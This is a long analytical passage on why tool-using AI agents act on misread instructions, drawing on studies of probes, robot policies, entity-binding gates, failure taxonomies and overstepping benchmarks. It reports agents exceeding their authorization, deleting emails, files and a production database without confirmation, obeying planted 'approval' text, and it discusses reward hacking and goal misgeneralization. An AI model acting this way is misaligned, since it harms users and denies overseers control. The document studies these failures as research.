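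A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is missing. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the parts of the image that showed the objects changed the answer, though probes found little there. In the last layer, a probe could read the count from those parts, but patching them no longer affected the answer. *Lost with a Map* (2026) found a similar problem in conversations where a user changes a detail of a request. Probes could find the old and new values where the user mentioned them, but at the point where the model had to act, they did little better than chance at telling which value was current. Larger models still behaved better, so they must have been getting this information from somewhere.

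With those cautions, there is good evidence that a model can have the right answer available and still give the wrong one. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), when the model chose the wrong value from several competing ones, a probe recovered the correct value 73.9% of the time, about 37 times the rate expected from guessing.

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) found a similar gap for stated relations that contradict common sense. One of their examples describes a world where smoking prevents lung cancer and asks a yes-or-no question about it. On 80 such questions, a probe recovered the answer supported by the text at least 96.9% of the time in every model. The models' answers were right only 35% to 52.5% of the time, and the gap did not close as the models grew from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

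These scores don't establish Ding and Zhang's claim that the spoken answer reverts to common sense. The correct answer to each question goes against common sense, so a model that always followed common sense should score close to 0%. A model that always said "yes" would score 47.5%, and one that always said "no" would score 52.5%. Most of the errors could therefore come from the model failing to turn what it has worked out into the right "yes" or "no", with common sense playing only a small part.

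They also tested whether Qwen2.5-7B uses the information their probe reads, by comparing the model's predictions for pairs of questions that differed in which of two things was the cause. Removing the relevant direction from the activations reduced the difference between the predictions by 96.3%, while removing a random one left it almost unchanged. So the model uses this direction to tell cause from effect. However, the test used 30 pairs that agreed with common sense, and pushing the activations along the same direction did not reliably correct the wrong answers.

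### Robots that pick up the usual object

The gap between storing an instruction and following it also appears in robots. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested four robot *policies*, programs that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The task was to pick up an object and put it in a basket. They kept the scene the same and changed only the object's name in the instruction, for example from "ketchup" to "milk", which was also visible and within reach.

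The table shows how often each policy went for an object and how often it completed the task with it. The "usual object" is the one in the original instruction for that scene.

| Setting | Policy | Went for requested object | Completed with requested object | Went for usual object | Completed with usual object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
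| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

With the original instructions, all four policies succeed on at least 98% of these simulated tasks. But π0.5 still did the usual task 64.9% of the time when an unrelated random sentence replaced the instruction, so the high success rates alone don't show that the policies follow instructions well.

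The policies do use language to some extent, though. Random sentences lowered their success on every set of tasks. On a set that varies the task's goal, success fell from about 97% or 98% to between 4% and 12%, presumably because the policies can't infer the goal from the scene alone. Changing the object's name also changed the movements that the policies predicted partway through their computation, even though they usually still reached for the same object.

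Jiang and colleagues then trained probes on two of the policies, π0.5 and GR00T, to identify the requested object from the activations for the instruction. The probes were almost always right. But the instruction contains the object's name, so a probe could succeed even if the policy had not connected the word "milk" with the carton on the table.

Their other measurements suggest where the instruction loses its influence. By one attention-based measure, it contributed only 9.7% of the input to π0.5's choice of movements on the real robot, and 13.5% for GR00T. In one example, the instruction was changed from tomato sauce to barbecue sauce, but attention from the words for the requested object still went mostly to the tomato sauce. Training on the robot tasks had also made the instruction's activations vary more with the scene and less with the requested object. Jiang and colleagues say that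 these patterns fit the failure but don't prove what caused it.

The robots' error is closer to a reference error. It isn't a structural misreading, because the relation is the same in both instructions (pick up this, put it in that) and the policy gets the object wrong. But it shows how a familiar situation can determine an action even when the new instruction has affected the system's computation. The same could happen with roles. An agent that has learned that Omar forwards things might process "Dana" correctly and still write to Omar.

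### Three ways to email Omar

Suppose a user asks an agent to have Dana forward the replies, and the agent emails Omar instead. Evidence from inside models suggests three explanations.

The model may never have encoded the relation. In that case, its activations represent Dana, Omar and forwarding, but not that Dana is the one who forwards. This is the plainest form of structural misreading. It is hard to prove, because a probe can miss information that the model has, but it could explain why Qwen3-32B did so badly when two people shared an object.

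The model may instead have encoded the relation without using it. A probe could find Dana's role in the activations, but the computation that produces the tool call doesn't use it, just as the model in Bogdan and Lindsey's experiment didn't use the copy of Alice's trait to name the tall character. This should also count as a misreading, because the agent still acts on the wrong relation and the effect on the user is the same.

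Finally, the relation may have influenced the tool call but been outweighed by a stronger influence, such as Omar's usual role. In that case, the agent read the instruction correctly but failed to carry it out, as many language models seem to do when they register a "not" but still give the forbidden answer. The word "Dana" should then raise the probability of writing to Dana, and weakening the competing habit should let the agent choose correctly. If the relation went unused, weakening the habit might make the agent's choice more random, but wouldn't make the agent favour Dana.

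The agent writes to Omar in all three cases, so a prior-driven reading can look the same from outside in each. Matched pairs can show that the agent favours the usual relation, and a probe can show that the correct relation was present in the model. To distinguish a misreading from an overridden instruction, a researcher has to change the stored relation and see whether the tool call changes. The binding experiments did this for short factual questions, but the robot study did not do it for the requested object.

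## What goes wrong when agents act through tools

An agent that emails Omar when it should have emailed Dana hasn't necessarily misread the request. Besides working out who does what, it has to find the real people and files that the words refer to, keep hold of the instruction while it works, stay within what the user allowed, and issue a call that does what it intends. The reminder request could fail at any of these stages:

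| Stage | Example of a failure | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the relations | The agent asks Omar to forward the replies to Dana. | Wording that makes the roles harder to swap |
| Picking the real-world thing | The agent writes to a different Dana. | Dana's surname or address |
| Retaining the instruction | After a long search through the accounts, the agent has lost "do not copy Sam" and copies Sam. | Repeating the limit just before the emails go out |
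| Respecting authority | The agent sends the reminders and also adds a late fee to each invoice. | A permission setting that keeps it from changing invoices |
| Executing the call | The agent writes to "dana", which the mail system expands to a mailing list that includes Sam. | A check on where the message will really go |

A fix for one stage often doesn't help at another. For example, including Dana's surname helps an agent choose between two Danas, but an agent that has swapped Dana's and Omar's roles will still write to Omar.

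Agents can lose an instruction because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time. When a long task approaches that limit, many harnesses replace the earlier part of the record with a summary, a step called *compaction*. If the summary leaves out "do not copy Sam", the agent can copy Sam without having misread anything. An instruction can also stay in the text but have no effect, as with the robots that kept reaching for the usual object.

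Execution can fail even when the model writes a sensible call, because other software may change the call afterwards. Suppose an agent wants to empty a backup folder and writes this command:

```
rm -rf "$BACKUP_DIR"/*
```

The shell, the program that runs such commands, first replaces `$BACKUP_DIR` with the folder's location. If nobody has set that location, the command becomes `rm -rf /*` and tries to delete everything on the machine. A log of the model's output would show only a command to empty a backup folder. The model can also get this stage wrong itself, as the agent did when it meant to save a file but clicked Delete.

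### The right tool and the wrong Alex

*Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) tests how well agents pick the real-world thing a request refers to. Its 60 office tasks involve emails, calendars, documents, customer records and support tickets. Most include look-alikes, such as two people named Alex or several old launch plans. Five models (Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet, two Amazon Nova models and Llama 3.3 70B) ran every task with six methods, for a total of 1,800 runs.

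The agent never used the wrong tool, but with the four methods that required it to act immediately, it acted on the wrong person, file or event in 24.0% to 26.0% of runs. Giving it a list of candidates didn't help, and hiding irrelevant tools lowered this rate by at most two percentage points.

These are reference errors, like writing to the wrong Dana, and would not arise in a firm with only one Alex. "Binding" in the paper's title means connecting a name to a real person or record, not to a role.

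Most of the errors came from a few tasks. The published percentages imply that eight tasks depended on dates or recency, such as which of several launch events to reschedule, and that five had no right answer because nothing in the instruction or the records singled out one target. The simplest method failed every time on these 13 tasks, which account for 65 of its 78 errors. It was bound to fail the five without a right answer, because it had to choose a target and the scoring counted any choice as wrong. Without those five, its error rate would have been about 19%. It made no errors on tasks with several document versions, similar customer accounts or near-duplicate records. The headline rate therefore reflects the mix of tasks more than how often office agents pick the wrong target.

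The other two methods put a gate between choosing a tool and using it. For "email Alex about the launch", the gate works like this:

1. The agent chooses the email tool. The gate looks up what this tool needs, which is a recipient and optionally a thread or an attachment.
2. It collects every plausible Alex from sources such as contacts, recent emails and calendar entries.
3. It gives each candidate a score *s* between 0 and 1 for how well that person fits the request.
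4. It lets the call through only if the best candidate scores high enough and clearly beats the runner-up:

s(best) > τ and s(best) − s(second) > δ

5. Otherwise the agent asks a specific question, such as whether the user means Alex Chen from the launch team or Alex Kumar from customer success.

Suppose τ is 0.7 and δ is 0.2. If the two Alexes score 0.85 and 0.80, the best score is above τ but its lead of 0.05 is smaller than δ, so the agent asks. In the experiment, the models were prompted to make this comparison, and no separately trained system produced the scores. One of the two gated methods also required the agent to record its evidence for each choice.

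Both gates eliminated wrong-target actions but completed far fewer tasks than the simplest method. The simplest method completed 74.0% of tasks, compared with 31.7% for the plain gate and 26.0% for the version that also recorded evidence. The plain gate prevented wrong actions in 78 runs and held back right ones in about 127. Suresh Babu and Indukuri report that the gates never asked an unnecessary question, but their count covers only tasks without look-alikes. Many of the tasks that the plain gate held back had a single right answer, which the simplest method found.

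In practice, how much a question delays the task depends on the user. The experiment ended when the agent asked, but a user could answer in a few seconds and the task would continue. That delay is worthwhile before deleting a document, but not before opening one.

The gate would not stop an agent from swapping two people's roles. If the firm has one Dana and one Omar, both names have an obvious match, so an agent that mixes them up passes every check. The study's measure of error has a related weakness, because it only compares the target in the call with the intended one. The errors in these tasks plainly came from look-alikes, but in the logs of an ordinary office agent, the same measure would count a message to the wrong Dana and a message to Omar as the same kind of failure.

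### Misunderstood intent in the failure counts

Studies that classify agents' failures could show how common misreading is if their categories separate it from other errors. *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) examined 170 failed runs from retail customer service, the handling of cloud computing incidents, web and file tasks, and a mixture of earlier studies. In each run, annotators looked for the first mistake the agent never recovered from and gave it one of nine labels. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages, which cover 169 of the runs.

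| Cause of the failure | Runs | Share of 170 |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreted the output of a tool or another agent | 52 | 31% |
| Did not follow instructions or the plan | 41 | 24% |
| Lacked information that the user hadn't given | 21 | 12% |
| Invented, altered or left out information | 17 | 10% |
| Misunderstood the user's intent ("intent–plan misalignment") | 13 | 8% |
| Ran into a safety rule or a website's access restrictions | 10 | 6% |
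| Could not reach a service | 8 | 5% |
| Had no tool for the request | 6 | 4% |
| Wrote a malformed call | 1 | 1% |

The 13 runs with misunderstood intent are the nearest thing to a count of misreadings, but Barke and colleagues define this category in two incompatible ways. In one place, the agent misinterprets the user's goal or constraints, and in another it understands the intent correctly but forms a wrong plan. In an example of the second kind, the agent knew what the user wanted but couldn't find some information on the web and kept trying to get it by email. The annotators repeatedly chose this label because email was a poor strategy.

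The category could also miss real misreadings. An agent that overlooks a "not" might count as failing to follow instructions, a much larger group. An agent that reads a tool's report that Dana replied to Omar and concludes that Omar replied to Dana counts as misinterpreting output. If an agent misreads the request but later recovers, the misreading isn't the cause of the failure, so it doesn't appear in the table.

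Six of the 13 runs came from retail, where a simulated customer explains in conversation what they want. None came from the 42 cloud incidents, where the agents follow a written troubleshooting guide. How often agents misunderstand intent may therefore depend heavily on the kind of work, although the numbers are small.

Having a model label many more runs wouldn't easily settle the matter. When GPT-5 judged the six retail cases three times each with only a checklist of the categories, it identified misunderstood intent in 1 of 18 judgments. It got 11 of 18 right after the researchers added a list of the rules each run had broken.

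Users' complaints don't provide a count either. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) searched 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities for cases where an agent handled a task in a way its user didn't expect. A language model found 6,623 such cases and sorted them into 23 categories. The most common complaints were that an agent kept running without making progress (15.4%), ignored an explicit instruction (13.0%), or departed from the expected procedure or an agreed plan (11.5%).

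None of the 23 categories covers misunderstood intent. The closest is "planning failure", at 1.8%, which includes plans that change the user's goal but also plans that are needlessly complicated. The model that sorted the posts was instructed to use the closest available category, so it would probably have classified a post about a misread instruction as one about an ignored instruction. Mittal and colleagues also excluded complaints that an agent wasn't good enough at a task, which may have removed some misreadings.

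Even with a category for misreading, counting Reddit posts wouldn't show how often users run into the problem. In a follow-up study, 73 experienced users read descriptions of the failures and said which ones they had encountered. The ranking by their answers had almost no correlation (0.03) with the ranking by Reddit posts. Participants also expected the more serious failures to be harder to notice. Misreadings may be especially rare in complaints because a user who gets a plausible result may not notice anything wrong.

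*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) classifies dangerous steps that agents take without any attack or malicious request. Its "Goal" category comes closer to what we need but is too broad, because it covers acting without the user's authorization, changing the target of an action, and going beyond the scope of the request. An agent might change the target because it swapped roles or picked the wrong Alex, but booking a hotel when the user asked only for a comparison involves neither mistake. The paper's frequencies also can't show how often agents make these mistakes on their own, because the researchers planted the failures in 400 of the 430 risky records.

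None of these studies separates errors in relations from other failures, so nobody can yet say what share of unintended agent behaviour is structural misreading. The 8% in Barke and colleagues' sample is neither a minimum nor a maximum for that share. Adding one item to the annotators' checklist, whether the call contains the right parties in the wrong roles, would help a lot in identifying reversed roles.

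### Doing more than the user asked

Researchers have better data on agents that overstep their authority. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 44 documented cases and develops them into 286 tasks. Each task specifies what the user asked for, what counts as completing it, and which actions the user did not authorize. In one, the user wants to know why some code won't compile and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix, but it also posts the user's sensitive code in a forum reply.

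Four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, ran the tasks at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents took an unauthorized action in 19.2% of runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the combination of model, effort and harness. The tasks were designed to put pressure on the agent, so the rate for everyday requests could be much lower. The count may also miss some unauthorized actions, because it includes only those the researchers had listed in advance.

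In 92% of the runs where an agent overstepped, it also completed the task. This is the main difference between overreach and misreading. An agent that posts the code on a forum does so in addition to what the user asked, while one that swaps Dana and Omar does something else instead.

The distinction is less clear when an instruction sets a limit. An agent that overlooks the "not" in "do not copy Sam" sends every reminder correctly but also copies Sam. A benchmark that checks only for forbidden actions can't distinguish this agent from one that understood the limit and ignored it.

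Most of the pressures in the tasks have little to do with grammar. They include an approved procedure that takes longer than a forbidden shortcut, an urgent item next to the assigned one, and an old permission that no longer applies. One type, which Zhang and colleagues call semantic ambiguity, involves a phrase with two workable readings, only one of which the user means. They report no separate rate for it, and an agent that picks the unintended reading may simply have guessed wrong.

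More reasoning barely changed how often agents overstepped overall, which was 19.3% of the time at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. This suggests that most overstepping didn't come from failing to work out what the sentence meant, since extra reasoning should have helped with that. The evidence is weak, though, because the models moved in different directions. At high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped less (13.9%, down from 17.0%) and Claude Sonnet 5 overstepped more (19.6%, up from 16.2%).

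Agents that consulted the user before completing the task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The experiment didn't control which agents asked, so asking may not have caused the difference. In 214 of the 313 runs in which an agent both overstepped and contacted the user, it asked its first question only after its first unauthorized action.

### What happens without a stated limit

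An agent can also overstep because nobody told it the limits of its task. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who casually asks an agent to tidy a folder. The folder contains two junk files, two project files and an old settings file with the only copy of some production passwords. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted all five files when running on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

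To test how much a stated limit matters, Qu and colleagues wrote 76 scenarios in two versions. The versions were identical except that one included a paragraph saying what the user had consented to. The table shows how often Claude Code took an out-of-scope action with each of three models.

| Model running in Claude Code | Limits stated | Limits removed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
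| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The most striking comparison, 0.0% against 17.1%, comes from running Claude Code with Z.ai's GLM-4.6. With Anthropic's own model, the increase was smaller but still large. These scenarios were hand-picked, and Qu and colleagues treat the differences as upper bounds. In a larger set of 500 scenarios, which also varied features like prompt style and the number of distracting files, the effect for GLM-4.6 fell to 2.6 percentage points.

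The agents almost always kept to limits that the prompt stated. When the prompt didn't state the limits, the agents had to infer from the situation that a password file might be worth keeping, so violations there aren't evidence that agents misread limits. Only the violations that occurred despite a stated limit, at most 3 of 76 scenarios per model, could be misreadings.

The difference between harnesses points the same way. On the 500 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but in only 1.1% of completed runs in OpenHands, a harness that asks before continuing. The model is unlikely to understand sentences that much better in one harness than in the other. Permission to continue without asking is a more plausible explanation, although the harnesses also differ in their built-in prompts and tools. The automatic scoring also exaggerated some rates. In a check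 of 50 runs, it flagged every violation that a human found, but about a quarter of the runs it flagged were not violations.

Keeping to a stated limit doesn't prove that an agent has understood it. The consent paragraph might simply make an agent more cautious about everything. A proper matched pair would keep the paragraph in both versions and reverse what it protects:

- "You may delete the logs but not the backups."
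- "You may delete the backups but not the logs."

An agent that becomes generally cautious would leave both kinds of file alone each time. An agent that assumes it should always protect backups would get the first case right and the second wrong. Only an agent that connects the "not" with the correct files would get both right.

### Crediting a request to the wrong person

When several people use the same agent, it also has to keep track of who asked for what. Suppose Omar manages the Birch account. In a shared chat, Dana writes "Close the Birch account", and Omar writes "Wait until Friday." If the agent attributes Dana's message to Omar, it will treat the closure as an order from the person in charge. It has interpreted both messages correctly but linked one to the wrong person. This resembles swapping the doer and the undergoer in a sentence, but here the mistake is about who wrote the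 message.

Zhang and colleagues report a related result, though their tasks have only one genuine user. In some tasks, the agent finds an outsider's text that poses as a legitimate instruction or a valid approval. Across 87 pairs of otherwise similar tasks, agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs with such text and in 23.5% of runs with ordinary pressures, such as an inconvenient procedure. False claims to authority are therefore not the main reason for overstepping in this benchmark.

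Even the 17.6% isn't a rate of wrong-speaker errors, because an agent may obey a planted message while knowing that the user didn't write it, or overstep for an unrelated reason. To test whether an agent tracks the speaker, a tester could swap the names attached to the messages in a chat and leave the text unchanged. If Dana originally asks to close the account and Omar, who is in charge, asks to wait, then after the swap the agent should treat the closure as a request from the person in charge.

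### Four reported incidents

The best-known accidents with agents involve the loss of many files or messages. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment researcher at Meta, reported that OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, had begun deleting emails from Yue's inbox. Yue had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to wait for approval before doing anything. By Yue's account, this had worked on a small test inbox, but the real one was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction to wait. If so, misreading was probably not the cause, since the agent had followed the same kind of request correctly before.

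Qu and colleagues cite another case from 2026, in which a coding agent erased the production database of a company called PocketOS, along with the backups stored beside it. The agent, Cursor running a Claude model, didn't ask anyone to confirm the deletion. As described, the central failure was that the agent took a destructive step on its own authority during a database migration.

In August an agent reportedly mistook a user's home directory, the folder that holds most of a person's own files, for a temporary backup. Removing a temporary backup can be reasonable, but the agent misidentified the folder, which is the same kind of reference error as emailing the wrong Alex.

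In September an agent reportedly deleted 48,000 files through a directory link, which makes a folder stored in one place also appear in another. A deletion that follows the link removes the original files, even though the command specifies only the place where the link appears. The incident counts as a failure of execution, unless the agent knew where the link led.

None of the four accounts describes an agent misreading who does what to whom. Such errors may not be rare, though, since incidents like these become news when the damage is large and obvious. The damage from an email that wrongly asks Omar to forward something to Dana is small and hard to notice, and the recipients may assume that the user intended the request.

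## Is it a different failure from goal misgeneralization and reward hacking?

When an agent emails Omar instead of Dana, the fix depends on why. If it swapped their roles, clearer wording should help. If it learned in training that forwarding jobs go to Omar, clearer wording may change nothing, and its developers will need more varied training examples. If emailing Omar earns a higher score, the problem is the *grader*, the person or program that scores the agent.

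### Defining the failures

In *reinforcement learning*, a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues used it to train agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets 10 points for reaching a coin and none for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

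The reward was correct, but reaching the coin and going right earned the same reward in training, and the agents learned to go right. Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralization when an agent gets a low reward in a changed environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a reward other than the intended one. An agent that dies or gets stuck has a capability failure instead. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels made the agents much better at going for it.

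Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extend the definition to systems that don't learn from rewards. They require three things of the system in the new situation:

- It is capable of the intended task. As a provisional test, a little tuning, such as a better prompt, should get it to do the task well.
- Its behavior doesn't fit the intended goal.
- Its behavior does fit some other goal.

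A "goal" here is only a description of behavior, so the system doesn't need to represent the goal internally or want to pursue it. One example is the language model Gopher. Its prompt contained ten sample dialogues in which the computer asked for the values of two unknowns in an expression and then evaluated it. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, Gopher output "What's 6?" It behaved as if its goal was to ask at least one question before answering.

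Reward hacking starts with a faulty reward. In a well-known example, a boat in a racing game spins in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, describe it as optimizing an imperfect stand-in for the true reward, called a *proxy*, and doing badly by the true reward as a result. If J is the total reward that a way of behaving can expect, a proxy is *hackable* when there are two ways of behaving, π and π′, such that

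J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Suppose a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point, but the robot's reward counts only the attic. Cleaning just the bedroom and kitchen scores 0 for the robot and 2 for the owner. If the robot switches to cleaning just the attic, its score rises to 1 and the owner's falls to 1. If the reward counted both the attic and the bedroom, it would still be an incomplete proxy for what the owner values, but it would no longer be hackable, because no change in which rooms the robot cleans could raise its score while lowering the owner's.

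Hackability means only that optimizing the proxy could go wrong. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as occurring when a system optimized for the proxy does worse, by the true reward, than some *base policy*, such as typical human driving for a self-driving car.

A structural misreading concerns neither a goal nor a reward but an instruction. The request about the replies names a relation and says who fills each role:

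```
requested:  forward(doer=Dana, undergoer=replies, recipient=Omar)
acted on:   forward(doer=Omar, undergoer=replies, recipient=Dana)
```

An agent structurally misreads an instruction when the instruction has only one reasonable reading and the agent acts on a different one, with the same terms but different relations between them. The relations include which terms a "not" or an "every" applies to. The agent's action must be one that would suit the wrong reading, so a crash doesn't count. The definition also excludes reference errors, which change a term, and cases where the agent reads a relation correctly but follows a stronger habit instead.

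### The argument for a separate category

The case for treating structural misreading as a failure of its own goes like this:

1. In a structural misreading, the error lies in what the agent takes the instruction to say.
2. The error should therefore vanish when the user puts the same request in simpler grammar.
3. It should not depend on what earns a reward, because the agent believes it is doing what the user asked.
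4. Goal misgeneralization and reward hacking can both occur in a system that has understood its instructions perfectly, or has none.
5. So structural misreading is a different failure.

Some direct evidence supports the second step. When Bogdan and Lindsey split "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food" into two sentences, most models went from making frequent errors to making almost none. Such an improvement is good evidence of a reading problem but doesn't prove one in every case, because a plainer sentence could also make an agent pay more attention to a rule it would otherwise have ignored.

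CoinRun supports the fourth step, since its agents receive no written instructions. Shah and colleagues also imagine an assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID pandemic, when she usually met friends in restaurants. During the pandemic, Alice asks for a video call. Rewording the request wouldn't help, because the assistant already understands it but keeps urging her to meet at a restaurant, falsely claiming that vaccinated people can't catch the disease.

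If the argument is right, the failures should respond differently when someone intervenes:

| Intervention | Structural misreading | Goal misgeneralization | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the request in simpler grammar | The agent gets it right | The agent still pursues the goal it learned | The agent still does what scores well |
| Swap the roles in the request | A prior-driven agent fails in one direction; an agent that is bad at roles can fail in both | The agent pursues the same goal both times | The agent does whatever scores well each time |
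| Tell the agent what it got wrong | The agent corrects its action | The agent may understand and carry on regardless | The agent changes course only if that helps its score |
| Change what the agent believes the grader rewards | No effect | No effect | The agent's behavior follows the new belief |
| Ask the agent to restate the request in other words | The agent states the wrong relation | The agent states the right relation but acts otherwise | The agent states the right relation but acts otherwise |

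Swapping the roles is a poor way to tell a reading driven by prior expectations from goal misgeneralization. Suppose one agent reads every forwarding request as a job for Omar, and another has learned the goal of giving such jobs to Omar. Both will pass when the user names Omar and fail when the user names Dana.

Correcting the agent is more informative, but mainly when the agent doesn't change its behavior. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a bot that went in the wrong order, the agent kept following and lost points, even though it could observe its own reward. But users can correct a language model in words, and a model with a misgeneralized goal might well comply. Compliance therefore doesn't distinguish among the three problems, though an agent that persists after a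 clear correction has probably not just misread the request.

An agent's restatement of a request doesn't settle whether it misread the request. Repeating "Ask Dana to forward the replies to Omar" doesn't show that the agent understood who does what. An agent that explains this correctly may still have acted on a misreading, because a model can encode a relation without using it when it acts. Asking for the explanation before the agent acts can also prevent the error, since spelling out a relation makes it easier to use.

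### Is it only a lack of capability?

A sceptic could say that an agent that swaps Dana and Omar just reads poorly, and that better models will stop doing it. Such an error looks like what *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls *capability misgeneralization*, where a system acts incompetently in unfamiliar situations, rather than goal misgeneralization, where it competently pursues the wrong goal.

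Some models lack part of the ability to read, but their other abilities still work, and an agent that misreads an instruction uses them to carry out the wrong one. Shah and colleagues make a similar point about the agent with the spheres. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck, and an agent that does nothing or acts randomly usually scores 0 or 1. When it followed the misleading bot, it navigated skilfully and got a heavily negative score. An office agent that can't make sense of a request will probably return an error, while one that swaps the roles sends a polite and convincing email to the wrong colleague.

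Making an agent more capable in general may not help either. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* points out that a system that gets better at predicting the effects of its actions can do more damage if its goal is wrong, because it plans more competently towards that goal. Similarly, an agent that gets better at using tools but no better at reading can do more damage when it misreads.

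Shah and colleagues' provisional test of capability can help with individual cases. A tester could leave the difficult sentence as it is and add a general hint, such as "work out who does what before you act". If the agent then succeeds, it was able to read the sentence but didn't use that ability. If it succeeds only when somebody rewrites the sentence, it can't read that construction, and the sceptic is right about that case.

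### Is a prior-driven reading a misgeneralized habit?

A harder objection is that "Omar does the forwarding" could be, like "go right", a rule that worked in training and stopped working later. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* that language models can learn such rules based on grammar. A model that has learned to answer "Where is Paris located?" with "France" may also answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless question with the same sequence of parts of speech.

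To study this under controlled conditions, they trained OLMo-2 models, whose weights are public, on 21,606 sentences that connected pairs of things, such as a place and its country. Each kind of fact had a grammatical pattern of its own, and the wording was deliberately neutral, for example that one thing "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" another. They then changed the sentences and checked whether the model still completed them with the right name. These are the results for the largest model, with 13 billion parameters:

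| Change to the wording | Usual pattern for this kind of fact | Pattern from another kind of fact |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 40% |
| Key words replaced by synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Key words replaced by antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words with the same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |
| Same meaning in a different structure | 84% | 50% |

With the usual pattern, reversing the meaning of the key words made no more difference than replacing them with synonyms, so the model evidently made little use of the words that stated the relation. It hadn't just memorized which names go together, because then a pattern from another kind of fact, such as an artist's genre, shouldn't have lowered its accuracy so much.

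The training data favored this shortcut unusually strongly, yet the model rarely answered complete nonsense. The evidence from models without the special training is more mixed. On a test of whether short texts are positive or negative, OLMo-2 7B's score fell from 85% to 48% when prompts with synonyms used an unfamiliar pattern. But it scored only 46% on prompts with antonyms even in the familiar pattern, so this model was using more of the meaning. Llama-4-Maverick's score barely changed, from 84% to 81%, on a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

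Such errors do arise the way the objection describes. In training, "read the relation" and "go by the usual pattern" give the same answers, so the model learns the easier rule, and later the two rules give different answers. One reply is that the model has misgeneralized a way of interpreting instructions, not a goal. If the user says "Dana is the person who forwards. Omar is the person who receives", an agent that still aims to follow instructions will write to Dana, while an agent whose goal is to give the job to Omar won't.

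This reply fails under Shah and colleagues' definition, which is based only on behavior. With the original wording, the agent acts as if its goal were to have the usual person do the job, and a better prompt would fix this, so the case meets all three conditions. CoinRun is also a less clear example than it seems. Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent might not recognize the coin in an unfamiliar place, which would be an error of perception. Whether a prior-driven reading counts as goal misgeneralization therefore depends partly on whether the definition is based on behavior alone or also on its causes.

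Errors without a usual direction make the best case for a separate category. A model that mixes up Alice and Bob, sometimes one way and sometimes the other, isn't achieving some other goal, so its behavior fails the third condition, even though each action fits a wrong reading of the instruction.

### Could the grader have taught it?

Graders often see only whether a result looks right, and a result that matches what usually happens tends to look right. Suppose that a share *u* of training requests asks for something unusual. A model that always does the usual thing gets these wrong, but the grader accepts its results with probability *a*. A model that reads the roles gets them right, and the grader accepts its correct but odd-looking results with probability *b*. If the grader accepts everything else, the scores are

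score(does the usual thing) = (1 − u) + u × a

score(reads the roles) = (1 − u) + u × b

With u = 5%, a = 90% and b = 60%, the careless model scores 99.5% and the careful one 98%, even though the careless model is right only 95% of the time and the careful one is always right. This grader is hackable in the sense that Skalse and colleagues define. Even if it accepted both kinds of result equally often, reading carefully would not raise the model's score. These numbers are invented, but automatic scorers for pictures might well behave this way, since they can share the biases of the generators they score.

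By the test in *Correlated Proxies*, the misreading counts as reward hacking if this training made the model less accurate than it was before. A drop from 98% to 95% would count, but a model that was right 95% of the time before training and still is has not reward hacked.

In either case, the finished agent may no longer be responding to the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reward hacking, a way of behaving, from *reward-seeking*, the degree to which a model's behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A model could learn to mark difficult software tests as "skip" out of habit, without representing a grader at all. Similarly, a careless grader could leave an agent with a habit of writing to Omar that persists regardless of what the agent later believes about its score.

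The third step of the argument is therefore too broad. Past rewards may well have caused a misreading, but the agent's present beliefs about rewards should not affect it. The table's prediction about changing the grader is also too simple, because it holds for agents that seek reward but not for those that hack out of habit. The categories can also overlap. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that developers can give a system a faulty objective, which the system can then misgeneralize.

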